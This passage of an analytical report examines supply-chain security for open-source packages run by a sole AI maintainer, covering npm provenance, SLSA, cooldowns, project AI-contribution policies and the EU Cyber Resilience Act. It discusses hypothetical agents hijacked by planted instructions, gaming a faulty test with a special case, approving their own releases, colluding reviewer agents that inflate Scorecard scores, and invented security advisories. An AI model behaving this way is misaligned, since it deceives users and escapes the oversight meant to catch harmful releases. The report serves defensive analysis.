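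The account freeze might have helped at axios, since the attacker had changed the email address on Saayman's account. But an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer may be able to publish without changing the address. Token restrictions have a similar limit. npm already lets a package refuse all releases published with a token, and Santos-Grueiro calculates that this setting would have stopped 20 of the 41 malicious releases in his reconstruction, but not the other 21, which came from attackers who had taken over a maintainer's whole account.

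Staged publishing is the change that matters most for an AI maintainer. Under it, a person must approve a release with a second factor, even if the release arrives through trusted publishing, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) explains that submitting a release for approval needs no second factor and works with any kind of token. An agent could therefore prepare and submit a release, leaving only the approval to a person.

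npm can confirm only that somebody supplied the second factor. If the operator gives the agent access to it, the agent can approve its own release. GitHub's plan to replace one-time codes with stronger methods, such as physical security keys, would make this less convenient, but a determined operator could probably still give the agent access.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, more than two years before npm. Since July 2026, PyPI has also refused new files for any release more than 14 days old. This stops an attacker from adding a malicious file to an old release that people already trust. Willison quotes PyPI's Seth Larson, who had not yet seen anyone use this attack.

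### What each kind of evidence proves

Suppose tidydate's build system produces version 1.4.3 from the public source code and publishes it on npm. Users could check up to four kinds of evidence:

1. **The registry's signature.** npm calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs it with npm's own key. A user's installer recalculates the fingerprint and compares the two. A match proves that the file has not changed since npm signed it, but reveals nothing about who wrote it. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires publishers to sign with their own keys, which identifies the holder of a key.
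2. **A Sigstore signature.** Sigstore is a signing service that removes the need for a permanent key. GitHub vouches for the identity of the workflow that is running, and Sigstore issues it a certificate that names the repository, the workflow and usually the branch. The certificate soon expires, so there is no long-lived key for anyone to steal. A valid signature proves that the signer had that workflow's identity at the time.
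3. **Provenance.** The workflow uses Sigstore to sign a record of which source code and which build process produced the file. The SLSA standard grades how far users can rely on such records. At level 2, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the record. At level 3, the service must also keep builds from influencing each other or reaching the signing key. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2.
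4. **A reproducible build.** Somebody else takes the recorded source code, builds the package again on another machine and compares the result with the published file. If the two match, the package contains what the source code produces, even if nobody trusts the original build system.

None of this evidence is available for every package. Among packages with regular releases, Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51.4% of the popular npm packages in his samples and 25.9% of the randomly chosen ones. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that the share across whole registries is far lower, between 2.0% and 6.6% depending on the registry.

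Solarin and colleagues also tried to rebuild packages automatically, using only information that the registry and the linked repository make public. They accepted a rebuilt package as a match if it differed only in details that do not affect how the code runs, such as timestamps. For packages without provenance, they got these results (the last column multiplies the other two):

| Registry | Could rebuild | Match among rebuilt packages | Match overall |
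|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The true shares are even lower, because the experiment left out packages with no link to a public repository. Most failures had innocent causes. Often the researchers couldn't tell which version of the source code had produced the package, or had used a slightly newer build tool than the maintainer. At npm's current rate of matching rebuilds, a user who refused every package without one couldn't use most of the registry.

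Packages with provenance had a higher match rate, but mainly because their maintainers already had tidier build processes. On the same set of packages, using the provenance record raised the overall match rate by at most 3.6 percentage points. In some cases, the record listed a different version of the source code from the one that produced the package, because the workflow changed the code after the build began.

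AI could make rebuilding much more practical. The researchers needed 30 to 60 minutes to explain each mismatch by hand, so they had a coding agent investigate another 134 packages while a second agent reviewed its conclusions. Downstream users could run such an agent without involving the maintainer.

### Three bad releases

Now suppose that tidydate has a well-isolated build system and a reliable rebuild, that it uses staged publishing, and that a bad version appears in one of three ways. In one case, a thief uploads it with a stolen token. In another, an attacker interferes with the build, so that the package contains code missing from the repository. In the last, an AI agent is tidydate's sole maintainer, and it merges a harmful change and publishes it through the usual workflow. A stranger's planted instructions may have led it to do so, or it may have added a special case to satisfy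 a faulty test. The checks would have these results:

| Check | Stolen token | Altered build | Merged by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm's signature | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Provenance from the usual workflow | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Isolated build (level 3) | Fails | Prevents the attack | Passes |
| Independent rebuild | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Maintainer's approval | Fails | May pass | Passes |

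The release published with a stolen token has no provenance, which is a useful warning to anyone who checks. The installer pnpm has an optional policy that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one, and it would have blocked both malicious versions of axios. But Santos-Grueiro found that only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a larger survey had any earlier evidence to compare with. In his reconstruction, the policy flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by adding their own evidence.

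The policy also blocks releases from honest maintainers. It stopped pnpm from installing the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. A maintainer's manually published security fix for an older version of the package semver caused 14 of those failures. Missing provenance is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that somebody has stolen an account.

An attacker has already altered a build at TanStack, by submitting a pull request that ran code inside the project's build system and then taking the workflow's short-lived credential during a release. The malicious packages had valid provenance naming the right repository, workflow and branch. Several reports described this provenance as SLSA level 3. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project behind the SLSA standard, objects that the build system did not meet the requirements for that level, and that one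 which did would have blocked the attack. This is correct, but it would not have helped a user in May, whose tools showed only that the provenance was valid.

TanStack was not the only project attacked this way. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had released through the projects' own trusted publishers. GitHub's June changes close the route used at TanStack. Both TanStack build runs that published malicious packages failed, and SLSA notes that an alert for releases from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. An AI maintainer could easily watch for such releases.

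Maintainer approval may not stop an altered build. If an attacker waits for a real release and adds something to it, the maintainer will probably approve it because they are expecting a new version. Comparing the staged file with a clean rebuild would reveal the addition.

The release that the AI merged passes every check because all the evidence about it is true. tidydate's workflow built it from tidydate's source code, and the rebuild matches because the harmful change is in the repository. Even a perfectly isolated build system would include the change in the release. The approval also comes from the maintainer, which is the agent. SLSA's documentation acknowledges that isolating a build does not ensure that the source code was written with good intentions.

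The checks still help by forcing a harmful change into the public repository, where anyone can read it. The code that activated the XZ Utils backdoor was not in the public repository. A newer part of the SLSA standard also records which identities were involved in a change and whether it went through the required review. Users could then see when only the agent had looked at a change, provided the agent's account was labelled as an agent's and the reviewer's account belonged to somebody else.

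### Waiting and scanning

Scanners and cooldowns don't depend on who published a release, so they could help with all three bad versions of tidydate. npm scans every new version for malware. According to GitHub, npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them containing malicious code. A person confirms each detection before npm acts, because wrongly flagging even 1% of releases would disrupt hundreds of legitimate ones a day. Independent companies also scan releases. According to Heffner's *Patch fast, let it bake*, Socket flagged the malicious axios release about six minutes after it appeared.

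A cooldown gives the scanners time to work. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, a strict seven-day wait would have kept out 40 of the 41 malicious releases, four more than a one-day wait.

Few projects used Dependabot's cooldown, which makes it wait before proposing updates to new releases, while it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after the cooldown became available, 135 had switched it on, usually for seven days. None later gave it up entirely. Among those that adopted it purely for security, more than half were responding to a warning from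 an automatic checking tool. This suggests that defaults and reminders are more effective than advice, and GitHub's decision in July to make three days the default will probably protect many more projects.

Critics object that waiting delays security fixes, and *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) points out that users often need these promptly. Dependabot avoids most of the problem by proposing security updates immediately. For many projects, a few days' delay would also make little difference. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that, in Java projects, 63.8% of fixes arrived more than 30 days late even with Dependabot's security updates, which people still had to merge.

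Attackers could exploit the exemption for security updates. Dependabot treats a release as a security update once someone has published an advisory about the flaw it fixes. If a hijacked AI maintainer reported an invented flaw and presented a malicious version as the fix, users might install it without the usual wait. Whoever publishes the advisory should therefore check that the flaw exists, preferably without relying on the maintainer's description.

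The other common objection is that a cooldown works only because somebody else installs the release first. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, calls these people "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", and insanitybit doubts that the figure of eight attacks in ten would hold if everyone waited. The objection is weaker for ordinary malware, because automated scanners flagged the bad versions of axios and Cline within minutes and would have done so even if nobody had installed them. It is much stronger for subtle attacks like those on event-stream and XZ Utils, which were discovered only because of trouble on users' machines and might have been discovered a week later if everyone had waited a week.

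The same distinction applies to a bad release from an AI maintainer. If a hijacker made the agent publish a program that steals passwords, scanners would have a good chance of catching it, even if its provenance were genuine. They would be unlikely to flag a package that wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, or a small change that removes a security check.

Paterson would move the wait to the registry. Every release would spend a few days in a public queue before anyone could install it. Debian, a Linux distribution, similarly holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. During the wait, scanners could examine the release, volunteers could try it, and users could see what had changed. Urgent fixes would need a faster route, like the one Debian's security team provides, and Paterson thinks companies could pay for it. The queue would protect everybody, including people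 who have never heard of cooldowns, but registries would need staff to run it.

The queue would also notify a project's maintainers that a release was waiting, which could have alerted TanStack's team before any user installed the malicious versions. If a package's only maintainer is an AI agent, the notice would have to go to a person as well.

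## Linux, LLVM and Apache: who may approve a change

A registry's checks start once a release exists. When tidydate's agent merged a harmful change, every check passed, partly because the agent was also the maintainer whose approval counted. Large open-source projects try to prevent this earlier, with written rules about who may submit a change and who may accept it. The Linux kernel, the compiler toolkit LLVM and the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of projects, all let contributors use AI. All three want a person to take responsibility for the result, but they differ in how much they allow agents to do.

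### Who signs, who discloses, who merges

Every patch for Linux needs a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that the signer has the right to contribute the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line, because only humans can legally certify this. Maintainers who pass a patch on must add their own line, so the rule also keeps agents from acting as maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin offered to write the rules down at a maintainers' meeting in late 2025, but did not commit to enforcing them. The rules now include a procedure for assistants that find bugs. The assistant should reproduce the bug, fix it, test the fix and state what it could not test, but it "must never send anything itself".

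LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* requires contributors to read everything a model has written for them before asking anyone else to review it. It bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, including review tools that post comments nobody has checked. The project's council has approved only one exception, a bot that uses language models to maintain the files for Bazel, one of the tools that can build LLVM.

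Apache relies on its system of committers, contributors who have earned the right to change a project's code. Apache's *GitHub Actions Policy* lets automated services update websites and documentation, but they may change code intended for release only if Apache's infrastructure team has authorised it in advance. *Applying the Apache Way to Emerging Technology*, Apache's guidance for projects new to the foundation, is stricter and reserves write access for "human committers only". Apache also requires at least three members of a project's management committee to vote for each release, so no project can have a sole maintainer, whether human or AI.

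The rules on disclosure vary more. LLVM expects contributors to label any contribution with substantial generated content. Apache's *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance* only recommends naming the tool. In May 2026 the Linux kernel's *coding assistants* page asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the model, while the current version refers to separate guidelines on generated content. Apache's guidance also notes that, since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required a label on AI-generated text for the public unless a person has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. An AI that published security advisories without this review would need to label them.

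Fedora's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) comes closest to addressing an AI maintainer directly. AI may help reviewers, but it may not be the "sole or final arbiter" of a contribution when the decision requires judgement. Automated tests may still reject a change that fails them. The person who authorises an automated system remains accountable for what it accepts.

| Project | Disclosure of AI use | Can an agent submit on its own? | Can an agent merge on its own? |
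|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Asked for in May 2026 | No | No, since it cannot sign off |
| LLVM | Required if substantial | No | No, apart from the Bazel bot |
| Apache | Recommended | Apps need Apache's permission | Not into release code without special permission |
| Fedora | Required if a significant part is unedited | A person must answer for it | Not where the decision needs judgement |

Participants in the discussion of Fedora's draft, *Council Policy Proposal*, disagreed about how strict the rule should be. One asked why Fedora should forbid AI decisions if somebody built a system that was 99.999% correct. Another wanted to change the draft's "should not" to "must not", which the council eventually adopted. The first participant's objection is reasonable for routine work such as rebuilding packages. But 99.999% accuracy on ordinary changes would be little evidence that the system could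 resist attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until they find a change that the system gets wrong.

### Bans on AI contributions

Some projects refuse AI contributions altogether. On November 11, 2026, the catalogue *Open Source Says No* listed 22 of them. Servo, a browser engine, accepts nothing generated by language models "or other probabilistic tools". The C library collection stb also rejects bug reports that an AI has analysed. In the autumn, *Add QEP428* by nyalldawson proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS.

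Copyright is one reason for a ban. Apache's guidance acknowledges that many AI tools don't reveal whether their output resembles their training data, and that scanners recognise only known open-source code, so a contributor may be unable to tell whether a model has copied something. A ban also spares maintainers from judging whether each contributor understands what their model wrote.

Maintainers often can't tell who has used AI, so a ban on it mostly deters honest people. It can also deprive a project of valuable help. Under a rule like stb's, Aisle's engineers could not have reported the vulnerabilities they used AI tools to find in curl. Bans make most sense for projects with enough human contributors to manage without AI, but most neglected packages have too few.

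LLVM chose a middle course. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that introduced its policy, cited a growing number of nuisance contributions during 2025. Under the policy, a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. LLVM also bans using AI to fix bugs marked as suitable for beginners, because people learn the project by fixing them. A project whose agent does all the easy work may therefore have fewer candidates when it needs a human maintainer. Candidates can already be hard to find; Wellnhofer could find no one to train for libxml2.

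### Does an AI count as the second person?

Under two-person review, two people must agree to a change before it enters the project, so one dishonest person or hijacked account can't add code alone. At its highest level, SLSA's *Source*, the part of the standard that covers source code, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to the final version of every change. It defines a trusted person as a human whom the project has authorised.

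Under this rule, one other person must review a change that a trusted person writes. An agent is not a trusted person, so a change it submits needs two human reviewers.

SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, from review. The robot qualifies only if nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code and it acts only in defined situations. An AI maintainer would fit these conditions poorly, since its operator can usually change its instructions alone and its job covers nearly everything the project does. But the organisation that grants the exemption also benefits from it, so downstream users should check whether a project has exempted its agent.

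Scorecard, the OpenSSF foundation's automated tool for grading projects' security practices, does not count reviews by bots, including AI. Its documentation explains that such reviews give no confidence that a second person understands the change, which would matter if, for example, the author suddenly became unavailable. In April 2026, Scorecard still described its code-review check as a check for human review.

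Scorecard's scores can still be misleading. Under its documented rules, several unreviewed changes by a person reduce the review score from ten to zero. If all of tidydate's recent changes came from an account that Scorecard recognised as a bot, the result would instead be "inconclusive". If the operator ran two agents through ordinary-looking accounts, with one writing changes and the other approving them, tidydate could score ten.

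Whether an AI reviewer is good enough depends on what the second person is for. An AI reviewer reads every line and can be very useful for catching mistakes. It can also explain the code to a newcomer after the author has gone, which partly answers Scorecard's concern. But it doesn't prevent one person from acting alone if the same operator controls both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it. An operator who wanted to add a backdoor could tell the reviewing agent to approve it.

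Using models from different developers helps with some of this. A backdoor in one developer's model would probably not be in the other's, and a developer that withdrew its model would not stop both agents. But models often make the same mistakes, and the same planted instructions can work on several of them. Using different developers also doesn't protect against an operator who controls both accounts. That would require a different operator for the second model, ideally one who loses something when tidydate breaks.

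### Whether people still review

A rule that requires human approval achieves little if the person approves changes unread. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that target in April 2026, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written changes. The number of reviewers had grown much more slowly than the number of changes, and review changed accordingly:

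| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. He and his colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also suggests that the AI reviewers caught many ordinary faults, or that much of the earlier human review had caught little.

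But a revert rate counts only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Until Freund found the XZ backdoor, the releases that contained it would have counted as successes. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. When He and colleagues looked for this, they found no sign that authors followed AI-written changes with unusually many fixes, but their data did not show which files a fix touched.

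The number of faults can also grow while the revert rate stays constant, and harm to users depends on the number. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. Rare attacks would barely change the revert rate. If ten of the study's 196,212 pull requests had contained backdoors and the company had later reverted all ten, the rate would have risen by about 0.005 percentage points.

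Review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without AI. Because comments fell for both, heavier workloads may have reduced the attention that all code receives.

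*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little previous involvement in the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is worrying because maintainers know least about newcomers' work. Reviewers aren't always lenient with AI, though. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

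None of these figures measures how well reviewers spot deliberate harm. Experiments that do have had discouraging results for both people and models. Attackers who kept refining their descriptions got nearly every vulnerability past AI reviewers, and people with AI assistance did slightly worse than the best AI auditor at finding sabotaged research code. A tired human would therefore not necessarily catch more sabotage than an AI reviewer, but a human reviewer from outside the project would still make it harder for the operator to act alone.

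### Limits on outsiders

Many projects responded to the flood of AI contributions in 2026 by restricting who may contribute. GitHub now lets maintainers limit who can open pull requests and bug reports, and a project can accept pull requests only from collaborators, who can already change its code. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that such measures reduce submissions but do not solve the problem of trust. The malicious XZ Utils and Shai-Hulud releases came from accounts that already had publishing rights. Chiang thinks projects lack reviewers and careful management of permissions.

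He is right about maintainers, whom these limits do not restrain. An AI that maintains tidydate would enforce them itself. The search engine Meilisearch, for example, applies its ban on AI-generated content only to "external contributions".

The limits could still make an AI maintainer safer in one respect, because an agent that accepts text only from known collaborators reads fewer planted instructions. But an AI-run project might have no human collaborators. If it also closed its bug tracker to strangers, the people most likely to discover a bad release could not report it on the project's page. Outsiders reported the bad releases of both event-stream and axios. An AI-maintained package should therefore keep a public channel for bug reports that the agent cannot close or edit, even if it restricts pull requests.

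### Reviewers from outside

If tidydate has no human reviewers of its own, other organisations would have to supply them. The cost depends mostly on how many changes the agent makes. The table assumes that each review takes 20 minutes, as it took Tarr, and that a reviewer costs $100 an hour. It compares a quiet package with one that changes as fast as XML-Parser did under koan, which made 95 pull requests in three weeks, a rate of roughly 1,650 a year. The last two columns apply the same pace to 700 packages, roughly the number that mattered most in Tsakpinis and colleagues' model of PyPI.

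| Changes per package per year | One reviewer, one package | One reviewer, 700 packages | Two reviewers, 700 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,300 | $2.3 million | $4.7 million |
| 1,650 | $55,000 | $38.5 million | $77 million |

The lower figures are small for an industry that depends on these packages, but the roughly $11,000 libxml2 had received by mid-2025 would pay for one reviewer for little more than three years. The higher figures show why an agent needs a limit on how much it may change. An operator could also save money by having AI reviewers examine individual changes first and people review the combined changes in each release.

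Finding people who know the code may be harder than finding the money. At 1,700 working hours a year, one full-time reviewer could cover about 50 quiet packages. Rinaldo already knew the 20 repositories he was responsible for, and he still missed that other people's software depended on XML-Parser's old behaviour.

A foundation is probably best placed to organise this, because it can hold a project's administrator account and refuse a merge before anyone gets the code. But it would have to find reviewers for projects that attract no volunteers, a task Apache's model normally leaves to the project's own community.

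Linux distributions already have people who package other projects' software and could review it. But they usually see a version only after its release, and holding it back protects only their own users, not someone who installs tidydate from npm. Their reviewers can also give in, as Anaconda's did when they merged the useless patch.

Large companies have the money to review packages, and private tests that the agent can't tailor its code to. A bank that relies on tidydate would have good reason to look for wrong dates in its own payments, but little reason to check the time zones of countries where it has no customers. Companies may also keep fixes to themselves. A group of companies that paid a foundation to employ reviewers would avoid some of these problems, provided no single company could decide which packages the reviewers examined.

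Whoever supplies the reviewers must be able to block a change, and the operator must not be able to switch off the review requirement unnoticed. SLSA helps with the second condition. If a project suspends a rule it claims to enforce, the record must show the lapse, and the project can claim continuous enforcement only from when it restored the rule. Downstream users could then refuse any version the agent merged during the lapse.

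If outside reviewers could refuse its changes, the agent would no longer be tidydate's sole maintainer. It would have about as much authority as koan, but the people reviewing its work would not be the ones who set it up.

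## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: who answers for a component no person maintains

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may give companies that rely on tidydate a reason to pay outsiders to review it, which few will do otherwise. Anyone who sells a product in the EU will have to deal with security flaws in everything it contains, including free packages written by strangers or their AI agents.

The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially on the EU market. Examples include routers, phone apps and electronic door locks. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act usually does not cover software that people only use remotely.

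### What applies now and what applies from December 2027

The Act has been in force since December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Manufacturers have had to report attacks and serious incidents since September 11, 2026. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, points out that this duty covers products they sold before then. Most other duties, including those on third-party components, start on December 11, 2027. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance changed none of the Act's dates, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (*On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

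Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website:

| Deadline | Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of it | Early warning | Early warning, saying whether somebody may have caused it deliberately |
| 72 hours after learning of it | What is known about the flaw and the attack, and what users can do | A first assessment, and what users can do |
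| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour report |

The manufacturer must also tell affected users. The European Commission considers a manufacturer aware of a flaw once a first assessment makes it reasonably certain of the flaw. The reporting website does not yet record that moment for exploited flaws, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so a manufacturer needs its own records to show that it met the deadline.

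This reading comes from the July guidance, which is not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow the guidance anyway.

### The manufacturer, the steward and the volunteer

A manufacturer is a person or company that markets a product under its own name or trademark. It must assess the product's security risks, design the product to address them, and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Breaking the main security requirements can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, by the software company noze. A manufacturer must also give users a contact point that is not fully automated, so it could not leave an agent to answer all its customers.

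An open-source software steward is an organisation, often a foundation, that gives a free project sustained support and keeps it viable for commercial use. It must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It has to report exploited flaws only to the extent that it takes part in development, and severe incidents only if they affect systems it provides for that work. Stewards face no fines, according to the European Commission's page about open source. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* says that an individual cannot be a steward, and heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* cites a working group that says most projects don't have one.

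An individual who publishes a free package without making a business of it has no duties under the Act. Under the European Commission's March draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a developer may collect donations, or accept a company's money to add a feature, without taking on any duties. A developer who gives security updates only to donors, however, is in effect charging for the software and becomes a manufacturer. By the same logic, tidydate's operator could let users help pay for the model, but could not sell them the agent's security fixes without taking on a manufacturer's duties.

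All these roles belong to "natural or legal persons", meaning human beings and organisations. An AI agent is neither, so it cannot have obligations under the Act. Somebody else has to be responsible for what it publishes, and the guidance was not written with this case in mind. Orrick reports that responsibility for free software lies with those who publish it and have primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Under the European Commission's draft, permission to change the code does not by itself make someone responsible.

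For a package with a sole AI maintainer, these tests can give conflicting results, because the operator owns the accounts but the agent decides what goes into each release. It is sensible to treat the operator as responsible, since it chose the agent and kept the power to stop it. Otherwise a company could avoid its duties by having a program handle its releases. The Commission may clarify this, as it has said it might issue guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

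For a hobbyist, the answer changes little, because someone who wrote a free package entirely by hand would have no obligations under the Act either. It matters much more if a company runs the agent. A company that published tidydate for free and continued to support it could be its steward, and would then have to report exploited flaws it became aware of. The Act's article on reporting does not specify whether a company is aware of an exploited flaw when only its agent has read the bug report describing the attack.

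### What a manufacturer owes for a free component

From December 2027, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds somebody else's component into a product, even if the component is free and its developer has no duties. The preamble to the European Union's regulation suggests four checks and asks for one or more of them, depending on the risk:

- whether the component carries the CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules
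- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list any known vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

tidydate would have no CE mark, because nobody sells it. It would probably do very well on updates and known vulnerabilities, since its agent works quickly. But a package can have a spotless record on both while its agent is hijacked or follows a poisoned rule file. Only the additional tests would have much chance of revealing a harmful change, and then only if they covered the right part of the code. None of the four checks asks who decides on releases or whether a person reviews them.

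When a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must report it to whoever maintains the component. It must also deal with the flaw in its own product, even if no one upstream responds. It could correct its own copy of the package, replace the package or remove the feature that uses it. If it writes a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer.

That last duty could end some of the wasted effort seen at libxml2, where Apple's version contained many unexplained changes. Apple, rather than a volunteer reading through the differences, would have to find any security fixes of its own among them and send them back.

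The volunteer owes the manufacturer nothing in return. FOSDEM's *Helpful replies for FOSS developers*, a one-page sheet from the open-source conference, suggests how volunteers can answer demands from companies. If a manufacturer wants a bug fixed at once, the suggested reply is that the developer has no obligations, and that the manufacturer must give the developer any fix it writes, free of charge. The sheet also says a manufacturer can't insist on a secrecy agreement before reporting a flaw.

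### A flaw in a door terminal

Suppose a company in Ghent sells terminals that open office doors. Visitors type in a code, and the terminal uses tidydate to check whether the code has expired. The only maintainer of tidydate is an agent run by a hobbyist. One Monday morning in 2028, the company confirms that burglars have used a badly formed date to make an old code work again.

The company must send the authorities an early warning by Tuesday morning and a fuller notification by Thursday morning. If it ships a correction on Friday, its final report is due two weeks later. It must tell affected customers what they can do in the meantime, such as switching off visitor codes. It must also correct the flaw in the terminals and report it to tidydate's maintainer, along with any patch it has written. The hobbyist has no duty to act. Neither does npm, because hosting a free package does not count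 as putting it on the market.

If the same burglary happened in December 2026, the company would have to notify the authorities and warn its customers, but it would not yet have to fix the component or report the flaw upstream.

Article 13 requires the company to report the flaw to the "person or entity" maintaining tidydate, but doesn't specify whether a message that only an agent reads is enough. An attacker who has hijacked the agent would learn from the report what the company knows. An agent might also publish the details before other users have a fix. The company would be wise to write to the hobbyist as well, if it can find an address.

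Sharing a patch does not guarantee that it will be published either, because the agent may reject it or merge its own version that fixes only part of the flaw. The company's customers would be safe, but every other product that contains tidydate would stay vulnerable. The Act puts pressure on each manufacturer separately, but not on the one party that could fix the package for everyone.

The warning could also have come much earlier. Suppose a user had described the burglars' trick on tidydate's page three weeks before, and the agent had closed the report as a duplicate. Nobody would have broken the law, because the hobbyist had no duty to pass the report on and the company did not know about it. The user could have alerted a national response team voluntarily, as the Act allows anyone to do. But to warn the company, the team would have had to know that the terminals contained tidydate.

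A malicious release would be easier to classify than the burglars' trick. If an attacker made the agent publish malware and the company built it into its terminals, that would be a severe incident, because the definition includes anything that puts malicious code into a product. Quiet misalignment fits the Act less well, because no attacker has exploited anything when tidydate saves the wrong year. The fault might still count as a severe incident if it damaged important data. A company must state in its early warning whether it suspects malice, which implies that accidents can qualify. But a company could reasonably conclude that a wrong date is an ordinary bug and report nothing.

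Reporting is separate from paying for damage. The Act's preamble refers to another EU law, Directive 2024/2853, which lets people harmed by an unsafe product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving fault. A missing security update can make a product unsafe. The company in Ghent therefore couldn't escape such a claim by showing that someone else's agent wrote the faulty line of code.

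### Whether companies will pay for maintainers

These duties give manufacturers a financial reason to support the packages they use. The company in Ghent has to deal with flaws in tidydate for at least five years, unless its terminals have a shorter expected life. If ten companies are in the same position, each can keep its own corrected copy, or they can share the cost of one person who knows the code. The earlier estimate for one outside reviewer on a quiet package was $3,300 a year, so each company would pay $330, less than half the cost of a day of an engineer's time at the same hourly rate.

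The Act also makes it fairly safe for companies to help maintain a component. According to the European Commission's draft, using a free component or contributing code to it does not make a manufacturer responsible for its compliance. A company that took over the project might become its steward, which would mean some extra work but no fines. The Eclipse Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, says the Act encourages manufacturers to collaborate more actively with projects. Projects may also receive public money. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* would track what share of a list of critical dependencies receives support through an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument".

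However, the Act does not require anyone to pay a maintainer, and paperwork will often be cheaper. A company that checks tidydate's update history and a vulnerability database has done two of the four things the preamble suggests. It can then record the result in a form such as the OpenChain Project's checklist, which companies can use to certify their own compliance programmes. A completed checklist does not add a second person to the project, but it does help a company find out which packages its product contains, which it must know to respond to a flaw within 24 hours.

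FOSDEM's sheet predicts that companies will demand component lists and compliance documents from volunteers, and advises volunteers to refuse or ask for payment. tidydate's agent would fill in every form within minutes for free. A compliance department comparing suppliers might well prefer the agent to a human maintainer who refuses, although the human's package could be safer. A manufacturer can also have its own AI write patches, which would satisfy the duty to fix flaws without giving the package a human maintainer.

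Companies will probably pool money for a few packages that would be very expensive to replace, such as libxml2, and document the rest. In either case, they will probably also send more fixes upstream, because the Act specifically requires them to share fixes. Nobody can test these predictions yet, because the component duties are a year away. The technical standards that would spell out good practice are also late. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* reports that a draft amendment in July moved the deadline for the two central standards, on secure development and vulnerability handling, to the end of October 2026.

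Two parts of the Act could lead to stricter checks. The Commission may set up voluntary security attestations for free software, which manufacturers and public authorities could pay for. These could cover whether a person reviews each release, which the preamble's four checks do not. The Act also lets buyers set stricter conditions than its own for the products they choose. A hospital ordering the door terminals could require the company to name someone, outside the agent's control, who can block a bad release of tidydate before it reaches the doors.
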